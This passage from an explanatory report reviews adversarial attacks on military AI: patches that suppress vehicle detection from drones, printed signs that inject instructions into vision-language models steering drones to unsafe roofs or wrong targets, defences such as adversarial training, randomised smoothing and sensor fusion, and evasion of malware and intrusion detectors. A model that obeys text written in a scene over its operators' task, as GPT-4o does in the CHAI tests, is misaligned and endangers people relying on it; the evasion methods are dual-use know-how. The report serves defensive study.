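| Main roof patch | 1.2 × 0.8 m | 1.2 × 1.2 m |
| Images used to design the patch | Photographs of the same place | Existing image collections from elsewhere |
| Purpose of the pattern | Lower the scores for cars | Increase the detector's overall error |
| Result | Average scores fell to 20–75% of normal | No patch worked as intended |

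In digital tests, the larger patches had reduced average precision from 0.45 to zero for one model and from 0.71 to 0.02 for another, and digital patches also worked on the desert images. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patches failed outdoors because of their scale. For example, a patch designed on satellite images would have covered 48 metres of ground at their scale, but they printed it about 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. They designed only one patch to tolerate changes of scale, from half to double size, and it did no better.

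Hartnett and colleagues used patches that created false detections inside themselves and sometimes drew attention away from nearby objects. They acknowledge that such a patch is a poor way to hide a vehicle, because it replaces one detection with several in the same place, but they put it on the Jeep to test it against many backgrounds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about patterns designed to suppress detections, such as those Du and colleagues used.

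*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for defence readers by much the same team, describes the trial less bleakly. It says that patches disrupted the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres). The two accounts may differ partly because they define success differently. In the report's example from 100 feet, the model detected the Jeep as two objects instead of one, an error that did not hide the vehicle.

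The two trials suggest that a patch can reduce a detector's confidence from tens of metres away if the attacker knows the model and has prepared for the site. Neither shows a patch working from higher than 60 metres.

### RAND's case that hiding attacks are a minor threat

The desert trial was part of the RAND report, in which Zhang and colleagues examine whether an enemy could use such attacks in a real operation. They imagine US forces using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy wants to keep hidden. Software combines the detections, and people check only the positive ones. The report does not cover decoys meant to cause false alarms, which are common in Ukraine, or attackers who alter data from inside a network.

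Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a threat to US military uses than academic research implies. They argue that such attacks require too much knowledge of the target, that patches fail at a distance, and that simpler ways to hide objects are often cheaper and more effective.

Their experiment gives little support to the first point. They trained a simple classifier on a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it was right 73% of the time. Attackers with complete knowledge of the model reduced this to 8%. Attackers who had neither the model's design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute, still reduced it to 18%. Blurring the substitute's training images to imitate a worse camera raised accuracy only to 20%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even attackers with this little knowledge made the classifier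 almost useless.

This was a digital attack that could alter every pixel, and Zhang and colleagues note that a substitute model may easily resemble the original because the photographs are so uniform. A substitute for a military detector trained on secret imagery would probably be worse. But drones crash on enemy territory, and Du and colleagues point out that a detector may come from open-source code. Alhajjar, writing for a NATO air power centre, adds that military opponents have the time and ability to develop attacks and often control the ground where the machines operate. He argues from means and motive and reports no trial of his own, so his argument isn't evidence that a patch would work.

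The claim about cheaper alternatives is more persuasive, although Hartnett and colleagues say they did not compare patches with such methods in their desert experiments. A camouflage net can deceive both people and models, and putting tyres on a bomber requires no knowledge of the enemy's software. The closest thing to a comparison is Woo and Lee's random pattern, which caused most of the loss of precision without any optimisation.

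Zhang and colleagues compared ways to mislead a system that identifies speakers in Mandarin recordings. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 70% under a sophisticated attack, to 56% with added static, and to 32% at a lower sampling rate. The comparison is not quite fair, because researchers had designed the sophisticated attack to fool speech transcription rather than speaker identification.

For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles cut average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back up to 56%. The bright spots might also prompt someone to look more closely.

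Unlike a net, a patch can stay on a vehicle while it drives. A person would notice a garish pattern, but that may matter less if people check only the images in which the model has found something, because they won't see the frames where the patch succeeds. Zhang and colleagues expect defenders to retrain a model easily once they discover an attack, but admit that attacks that cause missed detections are hard to discover.

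The argument about distance is strongest for high-flying surveillance. For comparison, the report describes a realistic mission in which the aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, about 250 km from the target. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field at that range, which is too large for a moving vehicle. The argument is less convincing for small attack drones, because they keep getting closer to the target. A patch that is useless at 1 km, where Ukrainian terminal guidance typically recognises a target, could start to work in the last 50 metres, although by then tracking software may already have locked on.

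Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, since a printed pattern does not affect radar. But they warn against simple majority voting and give the example of a fatal crash in 2018 involving an Uber test car that no one had attacked. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded her previous path each time, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

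### Why ten frames are not ten chances

A drone records video, so a patch has to work in many frames. Suppose a detector finds a vehicle in 90% of frames without a patch and 30% with one. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the patched vehicle ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The detector therefore has about a 97% chance of finding the vehicle at least once in ten frames, which makes the patch seem almost useless.

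Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate that, in video at 30 frames a second, even a patch that succeeds in 99% of frames would let the model identify a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They note that this assumes uncorrelated errors.

In practice, errors are correlated across frames. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same patch from nearly the same angle, in the same light and at the same size, and the same model processes both, so a patch that works in the first will probably work in the second. Du and colleagues' results also varied with the car and the lighting, which stay the same for many frames. The white car in the sunny car park kept most of its normal score, while the blue one in the shade lost most of it.

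Suppose, in the same example, that the angle and light suit the patch on two flights out of three. The detector finds the vehicle in 5% of frames on those two flights and in 80% on the third, so the average is still 30% per frame. Ten frames then give a 40% chance of at least one detection on each flight that suits the patch, and almost 100% on the other. The overall chance is about 60%, well below 97%. If all ten frames always succeeded or failed together, it would be 30%.

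Software may also require more than one detection before it reports anything, to limit false alarms. If it requires detections in three out of ten frames, and each frame has a 30% chance of detection, the chance of a report is only 62% even if the frames are independent. Operators gain much more from repeated looks by changing the conditions, for example by sending a second drone from another direction, than by collecting more frames from the same position.

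### Written commands for models that can read

The detectors in these trials are old designs, and Woo and Lee acknowledge that their results for YOLOv3 may not hold for other detectors. Some experimental drones now use vision-language models instead. These models take images and text together and answer in words, so an operator can ask which of two roofs is safe to land on. They can also read any writing in the image and may treat it as an instruction.

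*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the US Air Force's research office, tested whether signs could mislead drones. A language model generated short phrases for the signs, with feedback on how well each one worked. An optimiser then searched for a combination of phrase and colours that worked across many images. The attackers needed only black-box access to the drone's model, but they also knew the drone's task and the standing instructions its operators had given the model.

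The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The drone results are for simulated images that were not used in the optimisation.

| Test | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses an unsafe roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone identifies the wrong car as a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
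| Ground robot drives on, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Ground robot drives on, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The success rates on the images used to design the signs were 72.8% and 66.4% for landing and 92.0% and 92.5% for tracking. (The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking, which does not match its results.) In a separate flight simulation, a sign labeling a cluttered roof as safe diverted the drone there in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

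No real drone flew in these tests, but Burbano and colleagues printed signs for a small ground robot, photographed them with its camera in different positions and lighting, and counted the commands that the model gave. In one example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended doing so because of the instruction on the sign.

RAND's objections about knowledge and cost are weaker here, because the attacker does not need access to the model's internals and a painted sign is about as cheap as any traditional deception. Much of the attack's success depends on the choice of words. In the landing test with GPT-4o, well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Distance still limits the attack, since the camera has to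 resolve the letters.

Better models alone may not solve the problem. The signs misled GPT-4o on new images more reliably than they misled InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. Developers could train later models to rely less on writing in a scene, but a drone that ignores all signs would also ignore a real warning. Both models are older, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

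For now, the threat depends on which drones use such models. Software that only tracks a marked object, like the terminal guidance used in Ukraine, will not act on instructions written on a sign. A drone that takes spoken or written orders and chooses where to land would be vulnerable.

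## Defending image recognition: the GARD programme and a trial on vessels

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against altered images and patches, but most work only against particular attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to find defences that work against whole categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the agency also wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, and tests based on realistic scenarios, because the usual measures of robustness often had little to do with security.

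Most of the results DARPA made public are tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) announced four of them, built by Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Armory is a test platform on which researchers run a defended model against known attacks in a chosen scenario, then change the scenario and repeat the test. It relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018). IBM had started ART before GARD, and GARD's programme manager, Bruce Draper, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme "made it better".

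The third resource, the APRICOT dataset, helps researchers measure how well adversarial patches fool object detectors in the physical world. This matters because the patches in RAND's desert trial worked on digital images but failed outdoors. Google Research supplied the fourth, a set of "test dummies". These are defences that experts know to be broken, which other researchers can use to practise finding faults.

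Draper explained the decision to publish by pointing to cryptography, where methods have improved because anyone may try to break them.

### From DARPA to the Pentagon's testers

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and that some of its tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. He did not name any weapon or drone that uses a GARD defence. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* also reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

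The transfer of Armory had begun a year earlier. CDAO runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that develops software for testing AI models. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* explains that the company's engineers copied Armory into JATIC in 2023, changed it radically and planned to replace the public version with the result. The new version is Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*, which DARPA and JATIC contracts funded. A 2025 record at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows no change to the original code after 19 January 2024.

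ART has also continued in two forms. IBM donated the full library to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* is a smaller version for defence testers, with selected attacks, ways to measure the damage and an interface for people who write little code. HEART follows a shared standard, MAITE, so testers can use the same model and data with other JATIC tools.

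Some of those other tools deal with natural failures rather than attacks. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the company's Natural Robustness Toolkit, which alters images in ways that real operations might, and a second toolkit that helps explain a model's answers. DataEval checks the data for problems such as duplicates or differences between training images and those a camera now records.

JATIC was still on CDAO's website in July 2026. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* offers JATIC's software to military programmes, laboratories, companies and universities, but gives no number of users. It is also unclear how much of GARD's work testers still use. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, a guide to running several of the tools together, covers DataEval and both Kitware toolkits but neither HEART nor Armory. This omission is only weak evidence of neglect, because testers can install those two separately.

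The Pentagon's testing needs have also changed since GARD, which concentrated on image recognition. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that in March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit was looking for a new system that could test any supplier's AI, including how well people work with it and how it performs on a degraded network. The system must also launch automated attacks, including adversarial prompts, which are written inputs meant to mislead a model.

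### Training a model on attacked images

The most established defence, adversarial training, exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. Developers look for weights *w*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that solve

minimise over *w* the average over training images of [ maximum of *L*( *f*(*x* + *d*; *w*), *y* ) over all *d* with |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from the previous section. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it reduces the loss on the altered images. In practice, software takes a batch of images, attacks the current model to find a harmful change to each one, and adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance on the altered images. It generates new attacks for each batch because the model's weak points change as its weights change.

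Training this way takes a lot of computing. Several standard methods compared in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) use a ten-step attack during training. Each step requires a gradient calculation, and adjusting the weights requires one more, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computing as an ordinary run of the same length. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, because ten steps may not find the worst change.

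Adversarial training usually costs some accuracy on ordinary images too. A model may have learned to use fine details that help it tell two classes apart but that an attacker can easily change. Once the model stops relying on them, it loses that help on clean images as well. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 95% of clean images and on none of the attacked ones, while an adversarially trained model is right on 85% and 47%. If an enemy attacks a share *q* of the images, the two models do equally well when

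0.95 × (1 − *q*) = 0.85 × (1 − *q*) + 0.47 × *q*

which gives *q* of about 18%. Below that share the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall. A commander might still prefer the other one if the attacked images are the ones that show missile launchers.

The 85% and 95% in this example are invented, and the real loss of accuracy from adversarial training is hard to measure. *VanillaBench* (2026) examines 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It cautions that the best ordinary models often have different designs from the robust ones, so comparing the two mixes the effect of adversarial training with the effect of the design. A fair comparison needs an ordinary model with the same design as the robust one.

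The 47% is close to a published result on CIFAR-10, but that test limits how much an attack can change each colour value, and such limits do not apply to a roof patch. Researchers normally set the limit at 8 on a scale of 255. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with ten-step attacks correctly classified 47.0% of attacked images at that limit, 33.3% at a limit of 12, 22.3% at 16 and 11.5% at 32. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

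### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives up some accuracy in return for a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. An attacker's small change to the image has little effect because the noise largely masks it.

Cohen and colleagues derived the size of the change that the vote can withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

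*R* = (*σ* / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) ]

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *p*₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so

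*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

No attack, including any invented later, can change the answer without exceeding this radius. The radius limits the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the radius allows an equal change of about 0.012 to every value, or three steps out of 255. A full high-definition video frame has about 6.2 million values, so the same radius allows a change of less than a tenth of a step to each.

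More noise increases the radius only if the model can still recognise the noisy copies. Doubling the noise to 1.0 would double the radius to 1.28 if the probabilities stayed the same. But if the winner's probability fell to 0.7 and the runner-up's rose to 0.3, the radius would shrink to 0.52.

The software also has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. If 90 out of 100 copies get the same label, the true probability of that label could plausibly be as low as 0.84, which reduces the radius to about 0.5. Using more copies makes the estimate more precise but takes longer, and a drone has little time or battery power to spare.

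A large patch changes an image by far more than the certificate covers. In the earlier example of roof patches, a pattern of 1.2 by 0.8 metres seen from a height of 30 metres covers about 2,200 pixels, or 6,600 colour values. If it changes each value by 0.5, the total change is about 41, more than 60 times the radius of 0.64. Changing the three colour values of a single pixel by 0.5 each gives a total of 0.87, which already exceeds the radius. The guarantee no longer applies beyond the radius, though an attack may still fail there.

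The certificate does not show that the answer is right, either. If the model classifies most noisy copies of a tank as a lorry, the certified answer is "lorry". The certificate also does not cover a tank seen from a new angle or under a net, since such pictures differ from the original by much more than the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that certify regions of other shapes, along with several negative results on the limits of smoothing.

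### Attackers who know the defence

Most defences have no such guarantee, so evaluators have to attack them. A fixed set of old attacks is a poor test because an enemy who learns of a defence will look for ways around it. Evaluators therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends matching the test to its purpose. A spam filter whose internals stay secret may need only to withstand attackers who cannot see them, whereas a study of the worst case for a self-driving car's vision should assume a stronger attacker. Tests of a drone that can crash in enemy territory should also assume a stronger attacker, because the enemy could recover the drone and study it.

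A defence can look strong just because it makes attacks hard to calculate. An attacker usually follows the gradient, and if the defence makes the gradient tiny, jagged or random, the attack stalls even though images that would fool the model still exist close to the original. *MUTEN* (2021) notes that seven of the nine papers on defences at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on this effect, called gradient masking.

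A later defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", shows a model the same image at several resolutions with added noise and combines predictions from different layers. Its reported accuracy under attack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and the way of combining layers masked the gradient. Using standard adaptive techniques and the usual limit of 8 out of 255, they cut accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing, and 14% on CIFAR-100.

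The evaluators also made a mistake in the first version of the same evaluation, where a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, and they had to correct their results. Both errors were found because other people could repeat the tests, which is a good argument for the open tools GARD released.

Standard tests have made results easier to compare. AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank models. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, most were over 10 percentage points less robust than claimed. AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks, so a defence that scores well also needs testing with an attack designed for it.

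Larger models and more training data have raised robustness scores. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 rises with both but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. The 90% figure is where the trend flattens and should not be read as a leaderboard score. Progress is much weaker when the type of attack is not fixed in advance. *Auto-ART* cites a comparison of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

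### Three sensors on a small vessel

A second sensor can help even when the image model has been fooled. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested this at sea with a method called Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR). They used the *Bauza*, an uncrewed surface vessel that the University of Plymouth normally controls from shore.

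The *Bauza* has a camera, radar and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), over which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so they are easy to fake. DFCR combines the camera picture and the radar and AIS displays into one image. Three versions of the YOLOv8 object detector then look for camera, radar and AIS contacts and give each a confidence score.

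Three checks adjust these scores. The first tests whether the other sensors have also found the object, and the second tests whether the positions match once the software has converted them to a common view. The third compares the ship's size in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo, which makes it harder for a buoy to pass for an oil tanker. Each check adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the score stays between 0 and 1. If the amount is 0.3, a false contact with a score of 0.5 drops to zero after failing two checks. The operator sees the new score, but DFCR does not remove the contact.

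The team collected data over several days between 2022 and 2024 in waters off Plymouth and demonstrated attacks and defences on the vessel. The published measurements come from controlled experiments on these data, with 300 scenes for normal conditions and 100 for each of the main attack tests. The experiments measured loss, defined here as the average squared difference between the confidence score and the true value, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

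| Test | Detectors alone | DFCR | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | not tested |
| Altered pixels | 0.499 | 0.323 | JPEG compression 0.195, added noise 0.499 |
| Patch in the camera picture | 0.254 | 0.000 | Adversarial training 0.199 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | not tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | not tested |

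The altered pixels made the radar and AIS detectors report ships that did not exist. The attackers needed only the detectors' confidence scores. A search program used these scores to keep the most effective changes and vary them further. DFCR reduced the loss from 0.499 to 0.323, the 35% reduction that Walter and colleagues report for this "multi-pronged" attack.

That reduction probably would not have removed many false ships from the screen. The detectors' average confidence in them fell from 0.69 to 0.54, still well above 0.3, the default threshold for reporting a contact. JPEG compression, which discards fine image detail, lowered the average confidence to 0.33 and cut the loss by 61%. Walter and colleagues object that compression gave less consistent results, does nothing against other kinds of attack and can erase small, distant boats. These are good reasons to want another defence,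 but the two can work together, and the team did not measure their combined effect.

DFCR did much better against patches, because a ship that appears only in the camera image fails the checks. The comparison with adversarial training is less informative because the team added 197 ready-made patches to the training images, about a tenth of the total, instead of generating new attacks on the model at each training step, as the full method requires.

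None of the attacks was designed to get past DFCR's checks. The search program maximised the detectors' scores, and the patch targeted only the camera detector. DFCR has therefore not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how it works, which is the standard applied to "Ensemble everything everywhere".

### When sensors fail together

Sensor fusion works best when an attacker has to fool each sensor separately. If three sensors each accept a false ship 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will accept it once in 1,000 cases. If a shared weakness fools all three in 2% of cases, they will all accept it about 20 times as often.

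DFCR has such a weakness because its three detectors share a design and receive one combined image. An attacker who can alter that image can change both the radar and AIS displays at once, without sending any false radio signals. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) similarly reports that a standard attack found altered images that fooled every member of a group of image classifiers with the same architecture. Processing the raw radar and AIS data separately would probably be safer.

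An attacker can also make the false signals agree. Walter and colleagues fooled a simpler fusion system with carefully placed AIS messages and a small object, such as a buoy, that both radar and camera could see, so they added the size check. The check relies on their assumption that convincing radar echoes are hard to fake, which is more reasonable if the attacker is a criminal than if it is a navy with electronic-warfare equipment. False contacts may have begun to confirm each other in the last two rows of the table, where DFCR cut the loss by only 20% and 29%, compared with eliminating it for a single contact.

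Disagreement between sensors does not prove deception. A wooden boat may give a weak radar echo and carry no AIS transmitter, and a warship may switch its transmitter off. The checks that reject a painted ship could therefore lower the score of a real attacker. A vessel using these checks may also have to keep its own radar off to avoid revealing itself, leaving less data to confirm the camera's images.

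Faults outside the sensors that the software compares can affect its results. Radar measures distance and direction from the vessel, while an AIS message gives latitude and longitude, so the software needs the vessel's own position to match them. If an enemy spoofed the vessel's satellite navigation and shifted that position by 500 metres, the radar and AIS positions of real ships would no longer match, and DFCR would treat those ships as less trustworthy.

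## Evading detectors of malware and network intrusion

The networks that support unmanned systems may rely on models that detect malware and intruders. Attacks taken directly from image research mostly fail against such models, because an altered file still has to run and altered traffic still has to be possible. Several teams have succeeded by building these constraints into the attack.

### From files and traffic to features

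The features these detectors compute from raw data can be very simple. DREBIN, a widely studied detector of malicious Android apps, records whether each of thousands of components, such as a permission or a web address, is present (1) or absent (0). Intrusion detectors often analyze flows, which are summaries of one exchange between two machines, with entries such as its duration and the number of packets and bytes. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that flows take less computing to analyze than full packets and remain useful when the contents are encrypted.

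The software *φ* turns a file or an exchange of traffic *z* into features *x*, so that *φ*(*z*) = *x*. Feature space contains the possible values of *x*, and problem space contains the real files and traffic. An attacker who has found features that the model would accept as harmless usually has no formula for working back to a file that has them. Many files share the same features, and some combinations of features match no file.

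In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) ran a standard image attack against a detector of malicious web domains, altering a record of 15 connections from a single computer. The attack raised the total to about 234 connections and the average per computer to about 60. With only one computer, the total and the average must be equal, so no real traffic could have produced the altered record.

The same problem appears in a much smaller case. A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. Suppose a sender wants a mean below 300 and can add 60-byte packets but cannot remove any. After *k* extra packets the mean is

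(5,000 + 60*k*) / (10 + *k*)

The mean packet size falls below 300 bytes when *k* is greater than 8.3, so the sender needs 9 extra packets. The flow then has 19 packets, 5,540 bytes and a mean of about 292. An attack in feature space could lower the mean to 292 and leave the packet and byte counts unchanged, but 10 packets with that mean would contain 2,920 bytes, not 5,000. An attack in problem space changes all three numbers, and a detector that also flags flows of more than 15 packets would catch the altered flow. Lowering the mean below 100 takes 101 extra packets, and no number of them brings it down to 60.

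### Four conditions for a working attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions for an attack on real objects. The attacker needs available transformations, meaning changes they can make, such as adding packets. The altered object must keep its function, so malware must still do what its author intended. It must also be plausible to an analyst who inspects it. Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, the routine clean-up that may happen before the model runs, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code.

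No general procedure can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests to check function. The extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) changes the preprocessing condition to "absent artifacts", which shifts the emphasis to telltale traces.

Meeting the conditions usually changes more features than the attacker wanted:

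features of the altered object = *x* + *δ* + *η*

Here *δ* represents the intended change and *η* represents its side effects. In the packet example, *δ* is the lower mean and *η* is the nine extra packets and 540 extra bytes. Side effects can make an object look more or less suspicious. With software, the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance. For a digital image, *η* is zero because the attacker can set each pixel separately.

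Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if a matching attack exists in feature space. The strongest attack on real objects therefore cannot fool a model more convincingly than the strongest attack in feature space, so tests in feature space tend to overstate the danger. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection in industrial networks, makes the same point. Feature-space tests are still useful to a defender because a detector that withstood every permitted change to its features would also be safe from real files.

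### Malicious apps that pass as harmless

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They attacked two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its decision over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. The attack assumed full knowledge of both detectors. They altered only malicious apps that the detector had caught, and they only added material, to avoid breaking the apps' original functions.

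Neither detector caught any of the altered apps that the research software managed to build. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000. The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software crashed, so it is not the share of all malware that could evade detection. The team confirmed that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator but could not test everything each app does.

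Sec-SVM forced the attackers to change more features, but this hardly affected how ordinary the finished apps looked. Counting changed features therefore made the defence seem stronger than it was. Hardening also lowered the detection rate before any attack began. Of 5,952 malicious apps in the test, the unhardened detector caught 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%).

### Botnet traffic that obeys the rules

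FENCE, which the US Army and DARPA partly funded, applies similar reasoning to network data. The program changes the feature with the most influence on the model's answer, then recalculates every number that depends on it, such as totals and averages. Chernikova and Oprea tried it on a detector of botnets, which are groups of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. They trained the detector on two recordings of labelled traffic from a Czech university and tested it on a third. The detector used 756 features to summarise each one-minute window of traffic, and the attacker could influence 432 of them.

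The detector originally caught 397 of 407 malicious examples. FENCE then evaded it in 99% of cases, and with the larger changes it never needed more than 12 additional connections. The detector failed quite suddenly as the attackers increased the size of the permitted change. The chance that it scored a malicious example as more suspicious than a harmless one, a common measure of detectors, fell from 0.98 to 0.93, then to 0.77 and finally to 0.12, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

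In the published example, each of the twelve connections carries 87 packets and about 112,000 bytes, for a total of about 1.3 megabytes. That much traffic could probably pass unnoticed on a busy campus network. Chernikova and Oprea worked from logs and do not report sending the altered traffic over a live network.

Their second target, the detector of malicious domains, used records from a large company. This detector allows a direct comparison with an attack designed for images.

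| Attack on 412 malicious domains | Success | Are the altered records consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Image attack, unchanged | 98% | No |
| Image attack, with the records repaired afterwards | 0.5% | Yes |
| FENCE | 98.3% | Yes |
| FENCE, choosing features at random | 91.7% | Yes |

The second row is the best evidence here that attacks on cyber models are harder. When the altered records had to make sense, the image attack succeeded on only two of 412 domains (about 0.5%, which the paper mistakenly gives as 0.005%). But the success rate did not fall for an attack that respected this constraint from the start. The last row suggests that the detector was also rather weak, since choosing features at random worked nearly as well.

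Feature values that are consistent with one another are not always achievable in practice. In one FENCE example, the domain's registration age rises from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait nearly nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and say that a user of FENCE can exclude such features. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) addresses the same problem by separating features into those a sender controls directly, those it can only influence, and those it cannot control. For example, a sender chooses the size of its own packets but can only influence the replies.

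Chernikova and Oprea also tested attackers who knew the features but not the model. When the training data contained equal numbers of malicious and harmless domains, 40% to 58% of the attacks prepared on one model also fooled another. With 50 harmless domains for every malicious one, 95% to 98% did. Real networks carry mostly harmless traffic, so the higher figures may be closer to what happens in practice, although they come from only 62 domains. Adversarial training cut FENCE's success rate from 98.3% to 16.5%, but they tested the retrained model only against FENCE, the attack used to train it.

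### What an intruder can find out

A real attacker knows much less about a detector than one in a laboratory experiment. Apruzzese and colleagues consider an intruder who already controls one computer inside a network and wants to remain hidden. They examine the intruder's power over five things: the training data, the features, the model, the model's outputs, and the traffic itself, as opposed to the features derived from it. In the most realistic case, the intruder changes real traffic, guesses some of the features, and has no access to the training data or the outputs.

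An intrusion detector, unlike an online malware scanner, sends its results only to an administrator's console, which seriously handicaps an intruder trying to evade it. The intruder may still learn something if the network blocks suspicious traffic automatically, or can buy the same commercial product and practise on it. Each trial on the real network also risks setting off other defences, so a careful intruder might have to spread the trials over days or weeks.

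Most of the attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed assumed that the attacker had more knowledge or access than this. In one of the more realistic attacks, Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) altered real traffic while knowing only some of the detector's features, and reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. Another team evaded botnet detectors almost 80% of the time with a few dozen trials, but it could see the detector's output after each trial.

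The review also describes a phishing detector built into Google's Chrome browser. Anyone could install the browser and test as many pages as they liked, which allowed researchers to lower a malicious page's score from 0.99 to 0.45. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the attack would have been harder if the model had run on a protected server.

### Attacks and detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks need less information. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to attack Android malware detectors, with access only to each detector's verdict of malicious or harmless. The attack evaded seven detectors 78.8% of the time on average. The reported relative improvement over earlier methods was 20.9% to 39.2%, which implies that those methods succeeded about 57% to 65% of the time. Training detectors against REPLICANT also made them more robust in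 general than training them against earlier attacks.

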